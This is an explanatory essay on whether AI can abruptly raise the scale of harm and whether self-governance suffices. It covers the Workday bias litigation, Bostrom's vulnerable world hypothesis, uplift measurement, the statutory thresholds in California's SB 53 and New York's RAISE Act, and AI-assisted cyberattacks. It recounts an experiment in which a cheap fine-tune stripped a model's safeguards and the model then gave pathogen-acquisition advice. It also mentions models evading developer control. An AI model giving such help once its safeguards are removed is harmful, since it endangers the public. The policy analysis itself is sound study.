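# Whether AI can abruptly raise the scale of possible harm beyond self-governance

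## What is the claim that AI can raise the scale of harm beyond self-governance?

A technology's scale of harm is how many people, or how much of a society, one act or accident involving it can damage. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) argue that certain uses of it, such as cheap weapons design or the mass fabrication of evidence, can abruptly raise that scale and let a few people hurt very many. They conclude that self-governance, in which a company or industry sets and enforces its own rules without legal compulsion, is too weak for such uses. They want mandatory regulation, which imposes legal duties backed by penalties or by the power to block a product. Others accept the danger but doubt that mandatory regulation is the right remedy, and some doubt the danger itself.

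The dispute is of practical importance in the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. Scribner (2026), in *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario*, reported in September 2026 that the country had no mandatory national framework for AI companies. A voluntary arrangement could give the government up to 30 days of early access to new models, and several bills were before Congress.

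### A hiring tool and a weapons tool

Workday, a California company, sells software that employers use to sort job applications. Derek Mobley sued it in 2023. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, Mobley alleges that Workday's AI-based recommendation system discriminated against applicants by race, age and disability. Four more plaintiffs, all over forty, say they applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday and almost never got an interview.

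According to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025), Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications using its software in the period at issue, and the judge let the plaintiffs notify other applicants who might join the age claim. More than 15,000 people had joined by November 2026, when Workday asked the judge to break up the group, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). In Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), a company spokesperson calls the claims false and says the tools look only at qualifications. No court has yet ruled on whether any of the rejections was unlawful.

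If the plaintiffs are right, though, the damage grew one application at a time, roughly in step with the use of the tool. The rejections left records, and a court can order the vendor to change the software and pay the applicants, most of whom are still alive. This kind of correction is slow (the case is in its fourth year) and incomplete, since many applicants never learn that an employer used AI on them. But it works after the harm has occurred, and one bad decision does not make it impossible to help the next million people.

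Average performance is a poor guide to the safety of a tool that can help one person kill a great many. In a 2024 law review article on AI "black swans" (rare events of extreme impact), the legal scholar Noam Kolt notes that people can repurpose drug-discovery software to design chemical weapons. If a safeguard stops 999 of every 1,000 malicious attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts gets through is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. When a hiring tool wrongs one applicant in a thousand, its maker can compensate that applicant, but no court can compensate people killed with a weapon. Someone who gets help from the tool would still need materials, skill and luck to produce a weapon, and how much those requirements hold people back is one of the main things in dispute.

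Fabricated evidence fits neither picture neatly. A single forged video rarely kills anyone, and courts can often expose it later. But people worry that as forgeries accumulate, jurors and voters will stop believing recordings in general, and it is hard to say what could remedy that.

### The argument in steps

Writers put the argument in different ways, but it comes down to three premises and a conclusion.

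1. Some applications of AI let a few people harm many.
2. That rise in the scale of harm can come faster than institutions adapt.
3. Self-governance does not bind every actor capable of causing the harm, or it rests on incentives that stop growing as the harm grows.
4. Therefore governments need binding rules in place before the harm occurs.

A critic can deny any one of these and accept the others, and different evidence bears on each.

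To find out whether AI lets a few people harm many, researchers need to measure uplift, the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task that comes from using an AI system. A fair test also measures marginal risk, the danger beyond what existing tools such as search engines already allow. The relevant evidence includes experiments that give novices AI help with laboratory work, records of AI-assisted cyberattacks, and studies of how people judge recordings once forgery is easy. Someone who thinks making weapons depends mostly on hands-on skill and equipment will reject this step of the argument.

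Kolt argues that harm could grow abruptly because AI systems improve erratically. Simply training one model for longer took it from complete failure on logic and math questions to near-perfect accuracy, a change Kolt compares to water freezing. But a jump in test scores need not produce a jump in damage, and defenders get the new tools too. The cybersecurity events of 2026 are the best available check on whether damage can rise suddenly when abilities do.

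The premise about self-governance has two halves, and it needs only one of them to be true. One half concerns coverage. A careful company restrains itself and nobody else. Its promises do not reach a rival, or a stranger who has downloaded an open-weight model, meaning a model whose trained parameters anyone can copy, so that its maker cannot withdraw it. The other half concerns incentives. A company with $10 billion in assets can lose $10 billion. It loses that much whether it causes $10 billion of damage or $1 trillion, so past that point the threat of a lawsuit gives it no further reason to take care. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, counts this among the distortions that leave firms with too little reason to prevent accidents, along with competition and ordinary human bias. Kolt adds that the victims of AI harms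 may struggle to trace them to a developer, and that many people with small losses rarely manage to sue together. (The Workday plaintiffs are trying.)

Defenders of self-governance have replies to both halves of the claim. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, the most capable at a given time, and those companies care about their reputations, staff and customers as well as lawsuits. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI all said in September 2026 that AI development needs to slow down. OpenAI's Sam Altman added that his company did not need to wait for legislation before addressing safety. Such statements are easy to make, and the same article names competition and profit among the obstacles. How other dangerous industries have policed themselves, and whether AI companies have kept their earlier promises,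 are better evidence.

Even someone who grants all three premises can resist the conclusion, because the argument also needs the premise that binding rules would do better than the self-governance they replace. That premise is far from obvious. Law has the coverage problem too, since a statute in one country does not bind a laboratory in another. Regulation can also go wrong in its own ways. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) warns that industry may capture the regulator, that only large laboratories may be able to afford compliance, and that a regulator with enough power over AI companies could itself become the threat, by demanding backdoors or punishing those out of political favor. The record of mandatory rules elsewhere, and of voluntary codes backed by law, is relevant to this premise.

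### Two earlier versions

The claim's opening premises predate current AI. Joy (2000), then chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, set them out in the *Wired* article *Why the future doesn't need us*. He argued that twentieth-century weapons of mass destruction had required rare materials, protected information or large-scale programs, whereas genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would require none of these: "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them." He thought this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" would come within reach of individuals and small groups. He also thought the decisive breakthrough "could come suddenly", and noted that corporations under commercial pressure were doing the work, rather than government laboratories.

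Joy's fear differed from today's in that he thought the new technologies were so dangerous because their products could copy themselves. He hardly mentioned the idea that an AI system could tutor a would-be poisoner. His forecasts were uneven. He thought a breakthrough in molecular "assemblers", machines that build things atom by atom, was quite likely within 20 years, but none had come by 2020. His friend Danny Hillis, a computer designer, told him at the time that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them, which is the standard objection to the premise about speed.

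Joy's remedy was relinquishment: people should give up certain lines of research altogether. He pointed to the American decision to abandon biological weapons, and wanted a verification regime on that model, together with an ethical code for scientists resembling the Hippocratic oath. So he combined state enforcement with professional conscience and did not treat them as rivals. A reply to the essay in *The Invisible Future* grants that Joy is no Luddite and places him beside Einstein and Oppenheimer, scientists who had also warned about a technology they understood. (The philosopher Nick Bostrom later gave a general form of the worry its best-known name, the vulnerable world hypothesis.)

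*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) reports on a workshop held in Oxford in 2017. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and now head of Anthropic, was one of its 26 authors. Its central argument is that if an AI system can do the work of an attack more cheaply than a person, more people can afford the attack. If copies of the system are also cheap, attackers can strike more often and go after targets that were not worth the trouble before. The main example is spear phishing, which is fraud using messages tailored to one victim. It works better than mass spam, but it used to take skilled labor for each target, so criminals had to choose between quality and quantity. Automation weakens that trade-off by reducing the labor each message takes.

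Brundage and colleagues focused less on a single catastrophic attack than on many more attacks that were somewhat more effective. They thought the most massive harms, such as an attack on a weapons facility, were also the least likely, because governments and large corporations would get the best defenses first. They made four recommendations: policymakers should work closely with researchers, researchers should take misuse seriously, the field should borrow good practice from areas such as computer security, and everyone should bring more people into the discussion. None of the four was a call for binding law, although they allowed elsewhere that regulation "may be needed" where the people who suffer from poor security cannot improve it.

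Brundage and colleagues shared much of this diagnosis but stopped short of the conclusion, partly because of their paper's scope. They deliberately set aside the danger of a "race to the bottom" on safety between competing developers, along with unintended harms such as algorithmic bias. That left out much of the case against relying on the developers. Kolt makes that part of the case, arguing that companies will not invest enough in safety unless someone forces them to, because they are under pressure to outpace one another and bear only a fraction of the harm they cause.

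### Who is governing whom

People use "self-governance" for arrangements that work quite differently. In one, a single firm adopts its own policy. Many frontier developers publish a safety framework, which states the levels of ability at which the company will require stronger safeguards and what it will do when its models reach them. A single firm can act quickly. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to give outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access, with badges and company laptops. ABC News reported that Altman said OpenAI would follow. But a firm can also drop its policy quickly, and being more cautious than its rivals puts it at a disadvantage. Scribner calls this a prisoner's dilemma: everyone gains if everyone slows down, but a company that pauses alone risks falling behind.

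An industry body tries to solve that problem by getting rivals to move together. The usual example is the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers. *Beyond Training* (2026) defines industry self-regulation as a system in which the participants set the standards and enforcement relies on reputation, contracts and pressure between companies. The paper compares four ways of governing AI models in use and rates this one the weakest. Only self-regulation receives any "Blocks" ratings, for three measures that depend on a trusted outside verifier. It does better than the others on one point, keeping models' written reasoning open to monitoring. The ratings apply to an industry with no independent certifier, so little can be inferred from them about one that has accepted outside checks.

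A voluntary code agreed with a government is a written set of promises that companies may sign or leave, with no legal penalty for breaking it. Examples are the White House commitments of 2023 and the accord that six companies signed with President Trump in September 2026. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that the accord leaves open turning its steps into law later. A government's signature does not by itself make the promises binding, but it gives critics and legislators something to hold companies to.

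### From private policy to licensing

Many instruments fall between a company's own policy and a government license. They differ mainly in who writes the rule and what happens to someone who breaks it.

| Instrument | Who writes the rule | What follows a breach | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company policy | The company | Bad publicity; staff may object | Safety frameworks |
| Industry standard | Member companies | Pressure from other members | Frontier Model Forum |
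| Voluntary code with government | Companies and officials | Public and political criticism | White House commitments, 2023 |
| Official guidance | A public agency | Nothing directly | US AI Risk Management Framework, 2023 |
| Liability | Legislators and courts | Damages, after the harm | *Mobley v. Workday* |
| Compulsory insurance | Legislators; insurers set terms | Dearer cover, or none | Proposals for frontier AI |
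| Legal duties with assessment | Legislators and standards bodies | Fines | EU AI Act, on hiring systems |
| Licensing | Legislators and a licensing body | No license, no product | Hawley–Blumenthal proposal, 2023 |

The order is rough because soft instruments can gain legal or practical force, and hard ones can have soft parts. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's framework for managing AI risk imposes no legal obligation, but Kolt points out that it would still matter a good deal if governments wrote it into their purchasing contracts, or if insurers and courts came to expect compliance. The European Union's AI Act is binding, but the EU left much of the technical detail to private standard-setting organizations. That makes it partly co-regulation, in which industry writes or runs the detailed rules and the law requires, checks or enforces them.

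Licensing is the furthest option from self-governance because it applies before anything has gone wrong. The framework that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal published in September 2023 would have required licenses for general-purpose AI, under an independent body with the authority to audit developers. Liability applies only after someone has been harmed. That may be tolerable for the hiring tool, but it is the whole objection to relying on liability for the weapons tool.

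Legislators have not matched policy instruments to harms as the argument would suggest. The European Commission's 2021 proposal classed hiring systems as "high-risk" and required assessments and record-keeping for them, while Kolt found that European and American proposals largely neglected rarer, society-wide dangers. The EU added duties for makers of general-purpose models before it adopted the AI Act in 2024. The United States has no national framework, but the line between voluntary and compulsory measures there is less clear than that implies. Scribner reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models offline.

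## How do writers pick out the applications that change the scale of harm?

Legislators who want strict rules only for dangerous uses of AI need a way to identify them. A hiring tool is easy to tell apart from a weapons tool, but most uses fall somewhere between the two. Philosophers use thought experiments, researchers use controlled comparisons, legislators and companies use numerical criteria, and legal scholars use rules for deciding under deep uncertainty. These methods give different answers, especially about fabricated evidence.

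### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and no technology can be uninvented. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided black balls by luck rather than care, and he uses nuclear weapons to show how large a part luck has played.

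In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Later work showed that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom imagines that a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, because persuading colleagues to stop publishing would have meant telling them why. A government could have closed the physics departments, but some of the displaced students would have worked out the reason. It could have confiscated glass and batteries, but people would have hidden some. Bostrom expects that many cities would have been lost, and that even in the optimistic version the survivors would live with informants, police raids and continuous monitoring.

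Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition", which is roughly its present state. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns, and there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems. People's motives also vary so widely that a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it. By devastation he means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that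 it is false.

He sorts the possible vulnerabilities into four types:

- **Type 1, "easy nukes".** A technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely.
- **Type 2a, "safe first strike".** Powerful actors, usually states, can cause devastation and have an incentive to do it.
- **Type 2b, "worse global warming".** A great many people each gain from doing something slightly harmful, and the total is devastating.
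- **Type 0, "surprising strangelets".** A technology carries a hidden risk, and people who mean no harm set off a disaster by bad luck. (The name comes from a speculative accident in which a physics experiment converts ordinary matter into a strange form.)

The claim that AI lets a few people harm many is about "easy nukes", weapons that can destroy a city and are easy to make. Only a tiny share of people need to have destructive motives, because the world's population is so large. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred from using such weapons. In a population of eight billion, that is more than 8,000 people. If each could destroy a city, civilization would not last, even if everyone else were peaceful.

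For the same reason, Bostrom expects little from changing people's motives. Halving the residual might cut this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%. These figures can be reconstructed from the uncertainty about how many attackers a future weapon would need to devastate the world. It could be one or 100,000, so the possible range covers several powers of ten. Halving the supply of attackers reduces it by only 0.3 of a power of ten, and this changes the outcome only if the number needed falls between the old supply and the new one. If the number needed is spread evenly over three to six powers of ten, that happens in about 5% to 10% of cases.

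A weapon can also be harder to make and still threaten civilization if it is more destructive. If a small nuclear device took five semi-skilled people a year to build, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could spend that year making a pathogen that killed billions from a single release, Bostrom would expect civilization to end within a few years, because one success would be enough. By this test, AI help with biology is worrying even if it makes building a weapon only moderately easy, provided the weapon is extremely destructive.

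The hiring tool is far from fitting any of the four types. Fabricated evidence looks most like "worse global warming", because many people each gain something from a forgery and the damage to trust builds up. But Bostrom's definition would count a society that had stopped believing recordings as devastated only if the result was at least as bad as losing 15% of humanity, or more than half of world output for over a decade. The type of threat also affects the remedy. Punishing offenders afterwards and tolerating a few who escape can be enough when damage builds up slowly, but not when one person who can't be deterred can destroy a city.

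Bostrom writes that a single actor's decision to be more cautious would do basically nothing about a type 1 vulnerability, so one company's restraint is a poor remedy on his account. He argues that only two capacities would stabilize most vulnerable worlds: preventive policing good enough to intercept almost anyone preparing an act of mass destruction, and global governance strong enough to make every state take part. Mandatory regulation of companies is therefore not his general remedy either. He illustrates preventive policing with a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI classifies what the wearer is doing, and officers review anything suspicious. It would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output.

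Bostrom does not say whether such a system would be worth having. He acknowledges that it could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. But he argues that waiting is risky, because a surveillance system takes years to build and a dangerous discovery could be misused within days. He also mentions much narrower measures, such as licensing amateur biology, or having a few closely monitored companies synthesize DNA so that individuals do not own the machines. Most proposals for AI law are closer to these measures than to the Panopticon.

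### Hanson's and Nielsen's replies

The economist Robin Hanson replied to the paper in November 2018, before its journal publication, in a post titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* on the blog Overcoming Bias. He had yet to see a data series showing that guns, germs or hacking allowed ever smaller groups to do ever more damage, as people in the technology world were warning. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who held that a person working alone can kill no more people now than 2,000 years ago, and the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had found no strong trend in the damage done by small actors. On Sandberg's figures, an AK-47 and a nuclear weapon have about the same lethality per dollar, and the heavier weapons need big support teams.

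This is decent evidence against the idea that technology in general keeps empowering lone killers. It is weaker evidence against a black ball, which would break the trend by definition. A commenter on the post also pointed out that the cost argument overlooks theft, since thieves do not pay what a weapon cost to build. Someone who downloads an open-weight model does not pay what it cost to develop either.

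Hanson also cited the lawyers' warning that "bad cases make bad law". He argued that extreme scenarios favoring more government are hard to weigh against those favoring less, and he thought Bostrom had looked for unfamiliar benefits of governance but not for its unfamiliar dangers. Hanson wanted better capacities for governance too, but he objected to using remote catastrophes to decide how much governance to have.

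Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, is more sympathetic. A scientist who had long assumed that the world was friendly, he thinks the crux is whether there are "recipes for ruin", cheap, simple instructions for making something catastrophic. He complains that many technologists take it as obvious that there are none and never argue for it. He does not think the hypothesis is testable in the usual sense, because it concerns every technology people might ever invent. The danger of a technology also depends on its surroundings. Fire is less dangerous where there are fire engines and fire-retardant materials, and a pathogen is less dangerous to an immune population. So nobody can draw up a permanent list of dangerous applications.

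Nielsen also recounts the view of Ted Taylor, an American nuclear weapons designer, that a crude bomb would be alarmingly simple to make for anyone with plutonium. Cities are safe from that design because plutonium is scarce and guarded, while the knowledge is not especially scarce. If something similar is true of biological weapons, better instructions from an AI system add little danger until their users can also get the materials and laboratory skill.

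Nielsen urges extreme hesitation about the Panopticon and suspects there are other solutions. He does think researchers should explore "provably beneficial surveillance", a system that could detect catastrophic projects while giving very strong guarantees of liberty, but he offers no design for one.

### Uplift, and what to compare it with

Bostrom's test requires some idea of how easy a harmful task is, and a thought experiment cannot supply it. Researchers who study uplift get at it by comparison. They give one group of people an AI system and a similar group only older tools, set both the same task, and count how many in each group finish. Then

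extra harm ≈ (number of people who try) × (success rate with AI − success rate without) × (harm per success).

Suppose 2% of novices succeed at a task with a search engine and 5% succeed when they also have the AI system. The uplift is three percentage points, or 30 extra successes for every 1,000 people who try. If the task was a written virology test, though, this means 30 more people passed the test, not that 30 more could build a weapon. A study can measure the uplift accurately and still leave the last term of the formula almost unknown.

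The answer also depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose that 2% of novices succeed with a search engine, 3% with last year's best AI model, and 4% with a new one. The new model doubles the danger compared with the search engine, raises it by a third compared with last year's model, and adds nothing if a rival has already released an equally good open-weight model. A company deciding on a release may reasonably care most about the comparison with its rival, since holding back would protect nobody. But if every company reasons that way, the total danger can rise year after year without any single release counting as an increase.

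One solution is to set the baseline at a past date. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, measured help with biological and chemical threats against the tools available in 2021. Another solution is to exclude foundation models, which are general-purpose AI models trained on broad data, from the baseline. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, disregards the risk from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore point to a textbook or a website that contains the information, but not to a competitor's chatbot. It may be hard to judge whether an answer is "substantially similar" to public information when the model has assembled it from forty scattered papers.

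Researchers also have to decide which version of a model to test. Arbel, Tokson and Lin, in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, describe an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which participants asked a Meta model how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus in order to release it. The model, which Meta had spent an estimated $5 million training, refused. The researchers then spent about $200 on further training to remove the safeguards, and the altered model gave step-by-step advice. For an open-weight model, researchers should therefore test the version without safeguards. An answer from that version does not by itself prove uplift, because a person with a search engine might have found the same advice. Arbel and colleagues also concede that the recipe is not the hardest part of making and using a biological weapon.

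Marginal risk works differently for the other two applications. The natural baseline for a hiring tool, which does not help a malicious person complete a task, is the human recruiter it replaces. That recruiter may also be biased, and their reasons are harder to inspect. For fabricated evidence, the baseline includes photo editing, staged scenes and lying. A test of whether AI makes one forgery more convincing could show a modest effect and miss the larger change, which is that one person can now make thousands. It would also miss any loss of belief in genuine recordings, since that harm falls on people who never saw the forgery.

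### Numbers in statutes and company policies

Legislators need a threshold that a court can apply. SB 53 defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things: gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evades the control of its developer or user. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the casualty figure and these behaviors as if any one of them were enough, but the law requires one of the behaviors as well as the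 casualties or damage.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally set a different threshold for "critical harm". Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) gives it as 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The Future of Privacy Forum adds that the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, which is narrower than California's "foreseeable and material risk". The New York State Senate's amending bill repealed and replaced the original article, and PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* (2026) records that the governor signed the bill on March 27, 2026.

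New York and California now use the same definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, but there may be slight differences. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* indicates that New York counts a model's escape from control only if it happens "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", a condition that California attaches to a different provision.

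Companies set their own criteria. In the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set a capability threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which a model reached if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them.

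| Text | Size of harm | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2019 | At least as bad as 15% of humanity dead, or world output down by more than half for over a decade | Extremely likely by default |
| SB 53, earlier draft | More than 100 people, or more than $1 billion | Foreseeable and material risk |
| SB 53, as enacted in 2025 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | Single incident; one of three listed behaviors |
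| RAISE Act, before amendment | 100 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, per Davis Wright Tremaine | "Probable consequence" of the developer's activities |
| RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | As in California | Nearly as in California |
| OpenAI framework, April 2025 | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Separate capability thresholds for each kind of risk |
| Anthropic policy, May 2025 | No number in the threshold | Significant help to people with basic technical training |

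Bostrom's figure is about 24 million times California's. An attack that killed 500 people would be a catastrophe under California's definition but fall below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. Where to set the threshold is a judgment, and legislators have treated it as one. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of an earlier draft of SB 53 gives the threshold as more than 100 people, so the legislature halved the number while considering the bill.

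The further conditions exclude more applications than the numerical thresholds do. Help with a biological weapon clearly counts under SB 53, but the hiring tool does not, however many applicants it wrongs. If someone uses AI to make a video that sets off a riot in which 60 people die, the deaths exceed the threshold, but the model has not done any of the three listed things. A slow loss of trust in recordings also fails the single-incident condition. A billion-dollar fraud that an AI agent carried out by itself, using cloned voices, could count as theft. A hacking attack would not meet the cyberattack condition if a criminal closely supervised it, even if the AI system did most of the work.

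None of these numbers measures abruptness, or how few people it takes to cause the harm. A disaster that required a government laboratory would count under California's law just as much as one that a student could cause. The legislative findings in both laws do call for developers to take care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks".

The laws also use size as a stand-in for danger. They cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and put the heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. The California Legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose catastrophic risks, and that more legislation might then be needed. SB 53 defines how large a catastrophe is, but each large developer sets the thresholds it will use to judge whether a model could cause one.

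### Rules for what nobody can predict

A definition in a statute can cover only dangers that somebody has thought of. Kolt's black swans, a term borrowed from the writer Nassim Taleb, are by definition hard to foresee and seem explainable only afterwards. A list of dangerous applications drawn up in advance will therefore not include them.

Kolt proposes preparing for kinds of harm without trying to predict which application will cause them. He argues that the European and American proposals of the time paid too little attention to three things: general-purpose systems, whose failures can spread to everything built on them; the spread of AI tools to people who misuse them; and damage to institutions, which can be severe even when no individual victim suffers much. Fabricated evidence causes this third kind of harm. On this view it belongs with the large-scale harms, although it would rarely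 meet Bostrom's threshold or California's conditions.

Kolt wants regulators to anticipate large harms, use several unrelated kinds of rule so that one failure does not undermine them all, and prefer methods that still work as AI systems multiply. He also wants them to test the rules with experiments. For example, officials might plant flaws in high-risk systems and see whether people offered a reward can find them. Finally, he wants regulators to give extra weight to worst cases when they compare costs and benefits.

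The most extreme version of that principle, called maximin, is to choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose light rules yield a gain of 100 if all goes well and a loss of 1,000 if disaster strikes, while strict rules yield a gain of 40 or a loss of 50. If p is the probability of disaster, light rules are worth 100 − 1,100p on average and strict rules are worth 40 − 90p, so strict rules have the higher average once p exceeds about 6%. Under maximin, strict rules are the better choice even if the chance of disaster is one in a billion, because only the worst outcomes are compared.

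The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whose work Kolt draws on, thinks maximin is generally wrong for public policy but useful where nobody can assign probabilities. Kolt thinks AI involves this kind of uncertainty. He is less supportive of the version of the precautionary principle that puts safety ahead of everything else, because it neglects the benefits people lose by going without a technology.

Arbel and colleagues call AI "precisely the type of technology" that calls for maximin, and conclude that governments should regulate the technology itself as well as its uses. They argue that a general-purpose model will be put to uses its maker didn't intend, and that it is hard to contain once copies circulate. They also argue that separate laws for every risk would be slow to write and leave gaps, and that new dangers may appear faster than legislators can identify them. They want regulators to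 review systems at every stage from design to release, possibly through licenses. They thought it myopic when an IBM representative told Congress to regulate only applications, such as credit decisions and the screening of job applicants.

They respond to the objection that caution would forfeit enormous benefits by arguing that a regulated industry can still produce benefits, that governments can relax rules in an emergency, and that later generations can always choose to speed up, whereas extinction would leave nobody to choose. This reply is strongest if the worst outcome of regulation is delay. But a maximin reasoner has to consider the worst outcome of every policy, and Bostrom's captured world government is a very bad outcome too. Hanson's complaint about weighing one extreme scenario against another therefore fully applies here.

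Arbel and colleagues consider picking out applications largely the wrong task. The kind of licensing system they describe could cover both a biased hiring tool and a model that helps with pathogens, with different requirements for each. They still single out voice cloning and deepfake generators (tools that make realistic fake video of real people) as good candidates for regulation or prohibition, because these tools are so easily used for fraud and harassment.

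### Is a new capability reason enough?

The computer scientist Konstantine Arkoudas rejects most of this in *AI Risks vs the Risks of Plain Bad Code* (2024). Arkoudas grants for the sake of argument that AI's capabilities are unique, but replies that it "simply does not follow" that governments should regulate it more heavily. Blockchain was new and had many uses, yet a book club that records its loans on a blockchain needs no regulator. Arkoudas doesn't consider speed a sufficient reason either. The internet grew at an unprecedented rate in the 1990s, when the Clinton administration deliberately chose light rules, and Arkoudas credits that choice with helping it flourish.

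He would instead regulate problems, as the law does when it bans killing people with knives but not knives themselves. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already oversees software in reactors and the Federal Aviation Administration software in aircraft, and each knows the hazards of its own field. He thinks anyone proposing a rule should specify the harm it prevents, compare that harm with a sensible baseline, and look for side effects. By his account, ordinary software errors had by then done far more damage than AI. To show how a well-meant rule can go wrong, he cites research which found that complying with laws against money laundering cost more than a hundred times the criminal funds recovered.

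Arkoudas is right that novelty, breadth and speed are not harms. This is a stronger objection to Arbel and colleagues than to SB 53, which lists specific harms. It does not answer the weapons case, because "helps an amateur make a pathogen" is a specific problem by his own standard. His comparison with past damage has the same limit as Hanson's missing trend, because a record of modest losses is good evidence about ordinary failures but poor evidence about an event that would happen only once. The knife analogy is also weak, because a knife cannot kill a whole city and because the analogy depends on deterrence. The threat of prison restrains most people who might stab someone, but it does not restrain Bostrom's apocalyptic residual.

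Writers still disagree about where regulation would work best. If the hard step in making a biological weapon is obtaining DNA, a rule for the few companies that synthesize it might protect people better than a license for every large model, and it would fit Arkoudas's approach. Courts can tighten their rules of evidence against forged recordings, but that doesn't protect voters who see them on their phones. Employment law already covers hiring. The case for regulating the model itself is strongest where no such specific point of control exists, or where a capable enough AI system could help someone get around it.

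## Can steady progress in AI cause a sudden rise in harm, as in cybersecurity in 2026?

Most harmful projects take several steps and fail if any one step fails. This is one way steady progress in AI can cause a sudden rise in harm. Suppose an attack takes six steps, and the attacker has a 50% chance of success at each, regardless of how the other steps went. The whole attack then has a 0.5^6, or about 1.6%, chance of success. If AI help raises the chance at each step to 80%, the chance for the whole attack rises to 0.8^6, or about 26%. Making each step 1.6 times as likely to succeed therefore makes the whole attack about 17 times as likely to succeed.

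The last column of this table shows what happens if AI does not help with one of the six steps and the attacker's chance of success at that step stays at 5%.

| Chance at each step AI helps with | AI helps with all six | AI helps with five; one stays at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| 60% | 4.7% | 0.39% |
| 70% | 12% | 0.84% |
| 80% | 26% | 1.6% |
| 90% | 53% | 3.0% |
| 100% | 100% | 5.0% |

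Tests of single steps would show steady improvement, while the number of completed attacks would stay very low for a long time and then rise sharply. The effect is stronger for longer tasks. If a task has 32 steps, making each step 1% more likely to succeed (90.9% instead of 90%, for example) makes the whole task about 37% more likely to succeed.

The stuck step caps the attacker's chance of success at 5% per attempt, however good the AI becomes at everything else. Raising the other five steps from 50% to 80% multiplies that chance by ten, but only from 0.16% to 1.6%. The cap doesn't limit the number of attempts, though, and a thousand attempts at 5% would still produce about 50 successes.

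The model assumes that success at each step is independent, but a person who is good at one step is often good at the others. In the extreme case, where anyone who can do one step can do them all, the overall chance of success rises only from 50% to 80%, and there is no jump. The model also leaves out retries. An attacker who gets three tries at every step, with a 50% chance each time, succeeds overall about 45% of the time without any AI help, so the jump may already have happened where attackers lose little by failing and nobody notices. An attacker held to 5% by one hard step may instead find a route that avoids it. The model also makes the chance at each step depend only on the attacker, but a defender who is paying attention can lower it during the attack.

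### Claude Mythos Preview

Computer intrusions fit this model well, because an attacker usually has to find a flaw, turn it into a working exploit, and combine it with others to reach important systems. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was very good at all three steps. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that it could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

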